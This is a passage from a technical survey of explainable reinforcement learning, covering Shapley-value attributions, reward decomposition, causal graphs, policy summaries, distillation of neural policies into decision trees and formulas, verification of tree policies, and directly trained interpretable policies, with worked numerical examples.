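where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every subset C of the other features, and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known. This equals the average change in the output when feature i becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed.

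Suppose a car's policy brakes with probability 0.2 if it receives neither the distance to the car ahead nor its own speed, 0.6 if it receives only the distance, 0.3 if it receives only the speed, and 0.9 if it receives both. Distance raises the probability by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 if it is added first and by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. Speed raises it by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 if added first and by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 if added second, so its Shapley value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.7, the full increase in braking probability from 0.2 to 0.9.

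Shapley values divide a change in a policy's output among its input features, and they are the only division that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total change, features that always contribute equally get equal shares, and a feature that never changes the output gets zero. The fourth condition is that if a policy is a weighted mixture of two others, its shares are the same weighted mixture of theirs. Because the shares add up by construction, their sum is not evidence that an explanation is correct.

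The weak point is v(C), because a network that takes a distance and a speed as input can't produce an output from the distance alone. Retraining it without the speed would produce a different policy, and the network would process a placeholder such as zero as a real speed. Most methods therefore average the output over many speeds. The marginal version draws them from all the speeds the car has had, including some that never occur at the known distance. The conditional version draws only from speeds that occur at that distance.

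Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the difference between the marginal and conditional versions with a car that follows the arrows on two road signs. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. With no information, the car's probability of turning right is 0.5, the average over the two junctions. At the first sign, the marginal version assigns 0.5 to the arrow and 0 to the distance. The conditional version assigns 0.25 to each, since the distance alone identifies the sign and therefore which way the car will turn.

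Both answers are correct, because the marginal version describes which inputs the policy uses and the conditional version describes which inputs carry information about its action. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version because a network's output on an impossible combination of inputs may be meaningless. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), which applies Shapley values to Atari agents, uses it for a similar reason. The drawback is that the conditional version can credit an input that the policy doesn't use, such as the distances on the signs, which an engineer could cover up without changing how the car drives.

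Researchers also have to decide which output to divide among the input features. Many early studies applied SHAP, a popular software package for computing Shapley values, to a policy or a value function without examining what the result meant. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, showed that this can mislead. In one of their grid worlds, the best move is north from each of four tiles, and the return is 8 from the two southern tiles and 9 from the two northern ones. On a southern tile, the vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5 because learning it lowers the predicted return from 8.5 to 8. But hiding the coordinate would not affect the agent's performance, because the agent would go north anyway.

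The value function in this example is perfectly accurate, but it predicts the return of an agent that sees everything, so it can't show what the agent would lose by seeing less. Beechey and colleagues' method, SVERL, instead calculates the return the agent would get if it had to act without certain features whenever it was in the current state, but acted normally in all other states. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player always draws against a perfect opponent, so the value function predicts a return of zero everywhere and gives every square a Shapley value of zero. When the opponent threatens to complete a line, SVERL instead gives the most credit to the opponent's two marks, because a player who couldn't see them might fail to block.

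A feature can also affect behaviour without affecting the return. In the road-sign example, the car would have driven the same distance whichever way it turned at the first junction, so the arrow gets credit for the turn but none for the return. An engineer asking why the car turned right needs the credit for the turn, while one deciding whether the sign-reading camera is worth its cost needs the credit for the return.

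The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature. A four-by-four game of Minesweeper has 16 features, which gives 65,536 subsets in each of about 175,000 states. Beechey and colleagues describe this as about the limit for exact calculation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reduces the computation by training a model to estimate the values across many states, which introduces some error. For images, Qian and colleagues compress the game frames into 16 learned features and use those to explain the policy, but a learned feature has no obvious meaning to a person. One of their Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action in every state, so its Shapley values were close to zero. These values are correct, because no feature ever changed the action, but they don't explain why the agent had settled on it.

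To test a Shapley explanation, a researcher can withhold or change one input in a simulator and measure how the action or the return changes. If the explanation gives distance most of the credit for braking, the car should brake much less reliably when its distance sensor is off. This is a fair test of a marginal Shapley explanation, but a conditional one can fail it and still correctly describe how much information each input carries about the action. Researchers therefore need to state which version they used.

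### Rewards, causes and alternatives

Knowing which inputs mattered still leaves open what the agent stood to gain. Reward decomposition answers this by keeping different kinds of reward separate. Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed it as a method of explanation in 2019, although researchers had already used it to speed up learning. The designer writes the reward as a sum of named parts, R = ΣR꜀, and the agent learns an action value for each part. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

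Q(s, a) = Σ Q꜀(s, a)

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves this for weighted sums as well. The equation holds only if every part is calculated for the same policy. It would fail if, for example, the part for avoiding water were calculated as though the robot would always take the driest route from then on.

For the robot on the six-tile floor with a penalty of 0.1, the parts are as follows.

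| First move | Charger | Water | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Up | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |

Moving right gains 0.171 from reaching the charger sooner and loses 0.1 to the water. The same comparison explains why the robot changes its route when the water penalty passes 0.171.

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar comparison for Gopher, an Atari game in which the player hits a gopher and fills in the holes it digs. In one state, moving left without using the shovel has a value of 0.882 for the gopher and 0.683 for the ground, or 1.565 in total. Moving left while using the shovel has values of 0.486 and 0.73, or 1.216 in total. The agent chooses not to use the shovel because this adds 0.396 to the value for the gopher and takes only 0.047 from the value for the ground.

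Unlike a saliency map, the values an agent learns for each part of the reward are part of how it chooses, because it adds them up and takes the action with the highest total. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies the same idea to a robot whose actions are points in a camera image. For each part of the reward, a separate network estimates the value of every point, and the robot acts at the point with the highest sum. The designer has to split the reward before training. Someone given a finished policy can estimate these values by watching it play, but the estimates may not match the network's own.

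The parts also need to mean something to a person. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) suggests damage to enemies and damage to allies as parts for a strategy game. Pong gives rewards only for points won and lost, so there is little to split. Splitting the reward by type also doesn't show when it will arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the expected reward by future time step instead. For the robot, the expected reward for moving right would be −0.1 immediately and 1 on the next step, while for moving up it would be 0 for three steps and then 1.

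The action values are predictions, so a researcher can test them in a simulator by starting many games from the same state, forcing each of the two moves, letting the policy play on, and adding up the discounted reward of each type. If moving left in Gopher did not yield 0.396 more in gopher rewards, the explanation would misstate the consequences of the move. It might still correctly explain why the agent chose it, because an agent acts on its estimates even when they are wrong.

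Causal models trace how an action leads to its consequences. The best-known example, by Prashan Madumal and colleagues, is a graph in which nodes are quantities in the strategy game StarCraft II and arrows are labelled with the agent's actions. The method explains why the agent took one action rather than another by comparing their consequences in the graph. Experts have to draw the graph, and the method only works with a finite list of actions. Later work learned the graph from data with statistical independence tests, which become very slow as the number of variables grows.

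*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns the graph faster. Experts choose the variables, which in the strategy game MicroRTS are the numbers of each type of unit on each side. The method records how these change while the trained agent plays. For each ordered pair of variables, it fits a statistical model that predicts the change in one from the level of the other, holding the remaining variables fixed. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign. The resulting graph shows the agent's general strategy, and the same models can also produce a graph for any single moment in a game.

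In one such moment, the graph linked more barracks to more ranged units, and more ranged units to fewer enemy heavy units. In the steps that followed, the barracks produced a ranged unit that destroyed an enemy heavy unit. The graph also implied that building a heavy unit would reduce the enemy's heavy units, and it did so in a simulation of that choice. These results are encouraging, but a single run of a game would often turn out that way by chance.

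Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the graph predicted the agent's next action, compared with a linear model and a decision tree.

| Environment | Variables | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

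Building the graph for MicroRTS-Lite took half a second, compared with 7 to 21 seconds for two methods based on independence tests. In a small study, experienced players who saw the graph for a particular moment correctly predicted what would happen next in eight of eight cases, while those who saw Shapley values and earlier game states did so in four of eight.

A model can predict well from correlations alone, so good predictions don't show that the arrows are causal. The method assumes that the chosen variables include everything that affects both ends of an arrow, which is the same assumption that fails for sepsis records when doctors act on something nobody wrote down. Some arrows reflect the rules of the game, such as barracks producing soldiers, and others reflect what this agent tends to do. Zhang and colleagues say that the graph describes the policy's behaviour, not the computation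 inside the network. A researcher can test an arrow directly in a simulator by adding a barracks to many game states. If the number of ranged units does not rise, the arrow from barracks to ranged units is wrong.

A counterfactual state is a changed version of the current situation in which the policy would act differently. If a car brakes when another car is 20 metres ahead, the explanation might be the same scene with a gap of 35 metres, where the car keeps its speed. Saulières notes that such explanations are rare in reinforcement learning. A simple search can find a counterfactual state when the input is two numbers, but finding one is harder when the input is an image. In 2019, Matthew Olson and colleagues trained a generative network to produce altered Atari frames that lead the agent to choose a different action.

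Anyone can easily check the basic claim by feeding the altered state to the policy and seeing what it does. Knowing which part of the alteration mattered is harder. If the generated scene also has a lighter sky, the sky may be the reason the car no longer brakes. Restoring the original details one at a time would show whether it is. The altered state should also be one that can occur, since a network's response to an impossible image reveals little about how the policy behaves on the road.

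### Behaviour over many steps

People often want an explanation of a pattern of behaviour rather than of a single decision. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) give the example of a music service that answers 10% of all requests with the same song. Each of those choices may be reasonable on its own, and the fault is visible only across many of them.

Users can see more of a policy by watching a summary of its play. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, selects clips around states where the choice of action makes a large difference to the expected return, measured by the gap between the action values. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines summaries with decomposed action values, so that viewers see both the agent's actions and their expected rewards. A newer tool, ASQ-IT, lets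 users request particular clips, such as ones in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ends in lane 4.

The gap between the values of the best and worst actions isn't always a good guide to which states a viewer needs to see. On the six-tile floor, this gap is 0.28 on the wet tile, where turning back would waste two moves. At the start it is only 0.08, the smallest of any tile, because the wet and dry routes are almost equally good. A summary that ranked states by this gap would give the lowest priority to the start, where the robot chooses between the two routes.

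The clips in a summary show what the agent did, so any error is in what viewers infer from them. A viewer who has seen ten clean overtaking manoeuvres may conclude that the car always overtakes safely. Some user studies check these inferences by asking viewers to predict what the agent will do in states that the summary left out.

Rachum and colleagues propose making the pattern itself the thing to explain. They define a behaviour measure as any function m(π) that takes a policy and returns a number, with higher values meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, the measure could be

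m(π) = average over o in D of [1 − π(slower | o)]

where D is a fixed set of observations in which another car is close ahead. If the policy slows down with probabilities 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 in three such observations, the measure is (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 = 0.6. A measure can also express a contrast, such as the probability of overtaking minus the probability of staying in lane.

Calculating the measure requires only the policy's action probabilities, with no new driving, so it takes little computation and researchers can differentiate it with respect to the network's weights. This lets them adapt existing methods. Shapley values could show how much each input contributes to tailgating. COUNTERPOL, which finds the smallest change to a policy that would give it a chosen return, could look for the smallest change that would reduce tailgating. A third method estimates which training experiences made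 the policy more likely to take an action. It compares the direction in which each experience moves the weights with the direction that makes the action more likely. The same comparison could estimate which experiences increased tailgating, though only within one round of training.

Rachum and colleagues have not built any of these adaptations. They demonstrate the measure on a simulated four-lane motorway, where the reward penalises crashes and favours speed and the right-hand lane. The agent first learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85 over 4 million steps. It then learned to drive faster and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalty for the extra crashes. To track this, they picked six situations in which a particular action had led to a crash two steps later, and measured how likely the policy was to take those actions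 at each stage of training.

The main weakness of these measures is the choice of situations. A measure of overtaking that checks for a lane change 20 metres behind the next car will miss a policy that changes lanes only at 10 metres. A measure that includes situations the policy never gets into on the road will also count its responses to them, which may be arbitrary. Overtaking takes several actions at different times, so a good measure would have to combine them.

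An explanation of a measured behaviour, such as a driving policy's tailgating, needs two tests. The first checks whether the measure tracks the behaviour in actual driving. If the tailgating measure falls while the car follows others just as closely, it measures the wrong thing. The second checks whether acting on the explanation changes the measure. If the explanation is that certain training experiences caused the tailgating, repeating the training without them should reduce it. Because training runs differ by chance, this requires comparing several runs with those experiences to several without them.

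## Copying a neural policy into a decision tree or formula

A surrogate policy is a simpler copy of a neural policy. It is meant to describe the whole policy, whereas saliency maps, Shapley values and behaviour measures each describe some part of it. The original network is called the teacher and the copy is called the student. The student is usually a decision tree, in which each node compares one input with a threshold and sends the state left or right until it reaches a leaf that specifies an action. Other students are short lists of rules or linear formulas that compute one score per action.

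### Why plain imitation drifts

The simplest way to copy a policy is behaviour cloning. Developers run the teacher, record each state and the action it took there, and fit the student to these pairs as they would any classifier. The records don't cover states that the teacher avoids. If a copied driving policy steers slightly wrong and ends up near the kerb, where the teacher never drove, it was trained on no examples of how to steer back. Its next action is little better than a guess and may take the car even further from the recorded states.

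Small error rates therefore add up quickly. A student that chooses the wrong action in 1% of the teacher's states completes a 100-step episode without an error only 37% of the time. If every action after the first error is also wrong, the average episode contains about 37 wrong actions instead of one. As long as errors are rare, this number grows with the square of the episode's length.

In DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, the student acts and the teacher labels every state the student visits with the action the teacher would have taken there. Developers add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain the student and repeat. If the student strays towards the kerb, the next training set includes examples of how the teacher would steer back. The method needs a teacher that can label states at any time and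 a place where a half-trained student can safely make mistakes, so it can't be tried on patients.

### VIPER

DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher as equally bad. A small tree can't avoid disagreeing somewhere, so it matters which states it gets wrong. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a version of DAgger called VIPER that uses the teacher's action values to decide. Each round has four steps:

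1. Run the current policy for a fixed number of episodes. This is the teacher in the first round and the latest tree after that.
2. Label each visited state with the teacher's action and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from all the data, choosing each state with probability proportional to w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over the available actions.
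4. Fit a tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree from the top by choosing, at each node, the threshold that best separates the actions.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best in validation, which need not be the latest one.

V(s) is the return the teacher expects from state s, so w(s) is the most return that one wrong action there could lose. Suppose a delivery robot is beside a stairwell, where turning away is worth 10 and driving on is worth −90. The weight is 10 − (−90) = 100. In an open corridor, driving on is worth 10 and turning is worth 9, so the weight is 1. Now suppose 98% of the recorded states are in the corridor and the tree is so small that it must choose the same action in both places. An unweighted fit drives on, which matches the teacher 98% of the time but loses an average of 0.02 × 100 = 2 per decision. In VIPER's training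 set, the stairwell has a total weight of 2 and the corridor 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so the tree turns away. It matches the teacher only 2% of the time but loses an average of 0.98 per decision.

With more than two actions, the weight can overstate the loss from a likely mistake, because it reflects the worst action even if the tree is likely to confuse only the two best. When the teacher has no action values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of its action probabilities instead. This works only if those probabilities differ most in the states where the choice of action matters most.

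In a test on Atari Pong, VIPER trained a decision tree to copy a deep Q-network teacher. The network played from images, while the tree received the position and velocity of the ball and several measurements of its own paddle. A tree with 769 nodes won every game 21–0, as the teacher did. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to do the same. For an average winning margin of 20 points, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. The tree could not use the shortcut of following the opponent's paddle, because its inputs included no information about that paddle.

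### Proving things about the copy

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can check them. Every leaf of an ordinary tree covers a box-shaped region of states. A program can find how far the inputs can change before the action changes just by measuring the distance to the nearest box with a different action. This took under three seconds for each of five Pong states. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, was run on the same states with a network trained on the same inputs. It took 12 to 649 seconds on four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

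A proof that a policy never fails also requires an exact model of its environment. Atari Pong does not provide one, so the researchers wrote a simplified version in which the player keeps a ball bouncing off a wall. They set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same claim then applies from the ball's new position, so the player never loses. Because the tree and the ball's motion both follow linear rules within each region, the claim can be written as a long formula of linear inequalities, and a solver program can search for a case that violates it.

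The 31-node tree had scored perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavered and missed the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, so the copying had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues found the part of the tree responsible and added one node at the top that chose a safer action there, a more direct repair than most neural policies allow. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the failure. Each check took less than five seconds.

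The other proofs were narrower. In cart-pole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, a tree with a single question got a perfect score. The proof that the pole stays up covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also tried to prove that the cart and pole settle at their target position, but neither the tree nor the neural policy it copied did this, because the reward depended only on keeping the pole from falling. They had to copy a conventional controller with a tree instead, and the proof covers only a small region around the target.

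### Making trees smaller

Size becomes a serious problem on harder tasks. For half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, VIPER's tree earned a reward of 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. Each node is simple, but the whole tree is too large for a person to read.

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) presents OMDT, a method in which the developer fixes the tree's size and a solver finds the tree of that size with the highest return, without imitating a teacher. The solver maximises the sum of x(s, a) times the reward, where x(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits weighted less. One set of constraints makes these frequencies consistent with the transition probabilities, and another allows only the actions that a single small tree would choose.

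They compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 problems, limiting each tree to three questions per decision, and so to eight leaves. VIPER copied an optimal policy. On the scale below, a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy of any size scores 1.

| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 5 × 5 × 5 grid | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
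| XOR | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Noughts and crosses | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT matched or beat VIPER on 11 of the 13 problems and came close to the best possible policy on eight of them. In the three-dimensional grid, an exact copy of the best policy needed 68 decision nodes, while OMDT's tree performed equally well with seven.

Copying a teacher can waste a small tree's leaves, as happened on the frozen lake. The player crosses slippery ice with holes in it, and the teacher often takes a route through the right side of the map. VIPER's tree used some of its leaves to copy the teacher's actions there, but it could not follow the route well enough to reach that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. On XOR, CART does badly for a different reason. It chooses one threshold at a time, but the correct action depends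 on two inputs jointly, so no single threshold looks useful at first. OMDT's advantage therefore comes partly from better tree-fitting, not only from dropping imitation. However, OMDT requires a complete list of states and transition probabilities, which rules out most tasks that need deep reinforcement learning.

Pruning is more widely applicable. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with a copied tree of up to 1,024 leaves and repeatedly remove the nodes that the policy visits least. After removing each batch, they run the tree again. If the return has dropped too far, they restore the batch and try removing half of it. The test is needed because some rarely visited nodes are crucial. On a lunar-landing task, the tree kept 90% of the teacher's return with 1,024 leaves, 52% with 116 and 78% with 32. Some of the improvement from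 116 to 32 leaves may be noise, because the return varied so much between episodes, but stopping at 116 would have left a developer with a larger and apparently worse tree.

### Teams, continuous actions and trading

Copying becomes harder when several agents have to work together. In a test called physical deception, two defenders must cover two targets so that an adversary can't tell which one is real. If developers copy each defender into a decision tree separately, with its partner still running on the original network, both trees may learn to cover the same target. MAVIPER (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) grows the trees together, one level at a time. At each step it predicts what the other trees will do once complete and drops training examples that too few of them would get right, since one correct action helps little if the rest of the team fails.

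With trees four levels deep, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded in about 77% of episodes against a range of opponents, compared with 33% for defenders copied separately. The trees help explain the difference, since each MAVIPER defender relied mostly on the position of a different target. The separately copied defenders both relied on the position of the real target, which could also reveal it to the adversary. In two other environments, the advantage of growing the trees together was smaller or depended on tree depth.

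Robot joints need a different kind of tree because their actions are continuous. An ordinary tree gives one fixed force per leaf, so it needs many leaves to approximate a smooth response. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) puts a linear formula in each leaf and splits on weighted sums of inputs, so the boundaries between regions can slope. It then merges neighbouring regions that one formula can cover, and repeats the process in a DAgger loop. For Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the result can be as short as two rules, each giving the force as a linear formula in position and velocity.

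The table shows the share of the teacher's return that each copy kept and the copy's size, which is roughly its number of coefficients and conditions.

| Task | ORCAID | Size | Ordinary tree | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% | 24 | 99% | 185 |
| Swimmer | 90% | 62 | 95% | 2,384 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 103% | 146 | 5% | 4,147 |
| Hopper | 89% | 720 | 17% | 4,238 |
| Half-cheetah | 78% | 3,215 | 47% | 6,032 |

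The ordinary trees also used a DAgger loop, but without VIPER's weights. ORCAID's copies are much smaller for most tasks, though a copy with 3,215 parts is still not readable. Even with a small copy, the reader has to interpret a weighted sum of several angles and speeds instead of one threshold. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models rate readability. The language models mostly preferred ORCAID, but the researchers have not yet compared these ratings with human judgements.

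They also used the rules to improve the original networks. A swimming robot's task is symmetric, so a rule that works when the robot bends one way should work when it bends the other way. The researchers mirrored some of the rules and let the mirrored versions override the network wherever they applied. For the swimmer, this search found an improvement 61% of the time, of up to 4.2%. An engineer could keep a mirrored rule as a permanent override and would then know exactly how the robot behaves where the rule applies.

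VIPER and ORCAID both need to query the teacher during training. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) instead trains a linear student policy on a fixed set of the teacher's past decisions and its action values. Training raises the probability of actions with a high advantage (those better than the teacher's average) and penalises any difference between the student's action probabilities and the teacher's. Using the advantage helps when several actions are equally good. In a pendulum task with 100 actions, many of which had the same effect, it gave higher and steadier returns than pure imitation. In Mountain Car, pure imitation was enough.

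The method's lower bound on the student's return is very loose. It subtracts γ/(2(1 − γ)³) times the square of the largest difference between the two policies in any state. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, that factor is 495,000, while the highest possible return is 100. The bound therefore guarantees nothing unless the two policies' action probabilities differ by less than about 0.014 in total in every state, which a linear copy of a complex policy is unlikely to achieve. The fixed data also contain no examples of how to recover from the student's own mistakes.

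Dispoto and colleagues also copied a policy that traded a financial instrument using data on outstanding orders. Charts suggested that most of the teacher's inputs mattered, but the linear copy made a reasonable share of the teacher's profit with essentially one rule: buy if the orders to buy at the best price exceed the orders to sell, and otherwise bet on a fall. A manager can see why this might work, since a surplus of buyers tends to push the price up. But the test had no transaction costs, and a rule that trades this often could easily lose money once they are included. And because the teacher was a set of boosted decision trees, the experiment does not show that the method can find such a rule in a neural network.

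### When agreement is misleading

The main objection to surrogates is that a copy may have to be too large to read before it matches the neural policy closely enough to trust. Researchers usually respond by reporting fidelity, the share of states in which the copy and the neural policy choose the same action, but a poor copy can also have high fidelity.

Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a teacher walks left down a long corridor and turns off just before the end to collect a large reward. A copy that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the turn, so it earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere but collects a nearly equal reward at the other end.

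Qian and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice. Their method, ReShap, is a form of behaviour cloning that records 1,000 episodes of a trained policy and fits a decision tree, a logistic regression and a linear regression to its actions. For one lunar-landing policy, the tree matched the teacher's action in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. The logistic regression matched it in 73.0% of states and earned 198.4% of its return, so it may be the better policy to use, but it describes the teacher poorly.

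A small average error in continuous actions can also be misleading. On the inverted double pendulum, ORCAID and Cubist, an older rule-learning method, produced copies with the same average error. ORCAID's copy matched the teacher's return, while Cubist's earned 69% of it, because a slight error at the wrong moment topples the pendulum.

Perfect fidelity can also mean very little. In Ms. Pac-Man, one of Qian and colleagues' agents chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states, so a tree with a single leaf copied it exactly. Another of their agents did the same in Road Runner. The researchers set both cases aside as uninformative. The same problem can affect less extreme policies. If a car's policy brakes in 3% of states, a copy that never brakes has 97% fidelity. Researchers should therefore compare a copy's fidelity with that of always choosing the teacher's most common action. They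 should also report disagreements in states where a wrong action would greatly reduce reward, which VIPER's weights already identify.

Qian and colleagues also asked 50 people to work out which action a Ms. Pac-Man tree would choose in four states, and to rate their trust in it. This tests whether people can follow the tree, not whether they understand the network it came from. Because the tree's inputs were unnamed learned features, a participant could follow every branch correctly and still not know whether the agent was avoiding a ghost. The published questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree tests feature 13 first. That tree was also cut to three levels, while the returns come from the full tree.

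Fidelity stops mattering if the copy replaces the network. The tree is then the policy, and following its branches gives the exact rule behind every action. Milani and colleagues intend to deploy their trees in place of the networks, so they judge the trees by how well they perform. Proofs also apply only to the policy that the solver checked, so a guarantee about a tree is useful only if the tree is in control. However, the copy can earn much less return than the network. Ringer and Tokic's unpruned half-cheetah tree, made with Hector Kohler and colleagues' method, earned 5,023, while its teacher earned 8,898.

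A large tree is still hard to read after it replaces the network, and a tree that gets its inputs from a neural network, as Qian and colleagues' Atari trees do, still depends on that network. An accurate copy also reproduces its teacher's mistakes. A tree copied from the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin would probably run to the end of the level too, though a reader might notice that no node tests where the coin is. When the copy is the policy that will run, the teacher is used only for training, and some methods learn a readable program without one.

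## Training policies that people can read

Gradient training repeatedly makes small changes to a policy in the direction that raises the return. This suits a network but not a rule such as "brake if the gap is under 20 metres", because changing the threshold to 20.1 leaves the action the same in almost every state and reverses it in a few. To train a readable policy directly, researchers therefore smooth its rules during training, search over rules without gradients, or ask a language model to write them. Others keep the network but make its decisions pass through a layer of named concepts.

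### Trees with soft branches

A soft decision tree sends each state down both branches at once. The share that takes the first branch is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − t)))

where x is an input, t is the threshold and k sets how sharp the split is. Suppose a car's tree has one node that tests the gap ahead, with a threshold of 20 metres and k = 0.5. One leaf is full throttle (+1) and the other is full braking (−1). At 22 metres p is 0.73, so the car's action is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, a moderate throttle. Moving the threshold slightly now changes the action slightly, and ordinary policy-gradient training can adjust the whole tree.

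Andrew Silva and colleagues trained trees of this kind in 2020. During training, each node tested a weighted sum of all the inputs, which is hard to read. The team then hardened the tree by reducing each node to a yes-or-no test of its most heavily weighted input and each leaf to its most probable action.

Hardening can greatly change the behaviour. At 20 metres the car's soft tree coasts, but the hardened tree switches between full throttle and full braking. If a soft node has a weight of 0.6 on the gap and 0.5 on the closing speed, the hardened node no longer uses the closing speed.

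*DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) measured the loss for π-PRL, a 2022 method by Wenjie Qiu and He Zhu that learns short programs. Each program is either a single action or an if-else statement that takes an action if its condition holds and runs another program if it doesn't. During training, the conditions are soft and the policy is a weighted mixture of shorter and longer programs. Hardening keeps only the most probable program. The table gives average rewards over three runs, with PPO as the neural baseline.

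| Task | PPO | π-PRL, soft | π-PRL, hardened | π-PRL, retrained | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −98.6 | −172.5 | −178.6 | −171.8 | −110.8 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Half-cheetah with hurdles | −780 | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant in a maze | −657 | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

Further training after hardening often fails to repair the damage, because the surviving program may have too few branches to express a good policy. The loss is proportional to the weight of the discarded programs multiplied by how much better their actions were than those of the program that remains. DiPRL reduces the first factor by penalising the entropy of the mixture,

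H = −Σ p_d log p_d

where p_d is the weight of the program with d levels. A mixture split evenly between two programs has an entropy of 0.69, and hardening throws away half of it. With weights of 0.98 and 0.02 the entropy is about 0.10, and hardening throws away 2%. The strength of the penalty adjusts itself during training, because too much pressure early on fixes the program before the useful branches have developed. The argument covers only the discarded programs, so replacing soft conditions with hard ones can still cost something.

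DiPRL's programs matched PPO's perfect score on cart-pole and scored slightly or moderately lower than PPO on the other four tasks with discrete actions. They did much better than PPO on the hurdles and the maze, but standard PPO is known to struggle on those tasks. In the maze, DiPRL's final program scored lower than the soft mixture, so making the policy readable reduced its performance there.

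Another solution is to use the hard tree throughout training. Rohan Paleja and colleagues did this in 2022 with interpretable continuous control trees, which they designed for driving. Each node tests a single input, and each leaf contains a short linear formula for steering or acceleration. The hard tree always controls the car, but training calculates the gradient as though the branches were soft. That gradient is approximate, but the tree loses no performance at the end because it needs no hardening step. In simulated driving, the trees matched neural policies or outperformed them by up to 33%, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters.

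Nicholay Topin and colleagues (2021) changed the task instead of the tree. In their iterative bounding method, the agent receives only a lower and an upper bound for each input, not its true value. It can either act or take a small penalty to test whether an input is above some value. A test tightens the bounds without advancing the environment, and each action resets them to their full range. Because the agent's choices depend only on the bounds, its tests are the nodes of a tree and its actions are the leaves. A neural network can therefore learn the policy, and developers can extract an exactly equivalent tree by following the network's choices from the widest bounds. The critic receives the true inputs during training, which makes learning easier.

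Penalising each question keeps the tree small, but it can also change the agent's behaviour. On the six-tile floor with a water penalty of 0.2, the dry route has a return of 0.729 and the wet route 0.7. To take the dry route, the robot has to ask seven questions in total, checking whether it is in the bottom row and, once in the top row, whether it has reached the last column. If each question carries a penalty of 0.01 and only moves are discounted, the dry route's return falls to 0.670. The wet route's return stays at 0.7 because the robot always moves right and needs no questions, so the robot goes through the water. The dry route is better only if the question penalty is less than about 0.005.

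### Concept bottlenecks

Short rules are of little use if their inputs are pixels. A concept bottleneck is a layer that turns the observation into properties people can name, such as "holding the key" or "door to the right", and the policy chooses its action from these properties alone. When a network learns the concepts, a typical training loss is

L = L_task + β Σⱼ L(ĉⱼ, cⱼ)

Here L_task is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, cⱼ is the true value of concept j, ĉⱼ is the network's estimate, and β sets the weight of the concept loss. For a yes-or-no concept, the concept loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. If the agent is holding the key, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an estimate of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. Training therefore needs correct labels for the concepts. A simulator can often supply them, but otherwise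 people may have to.

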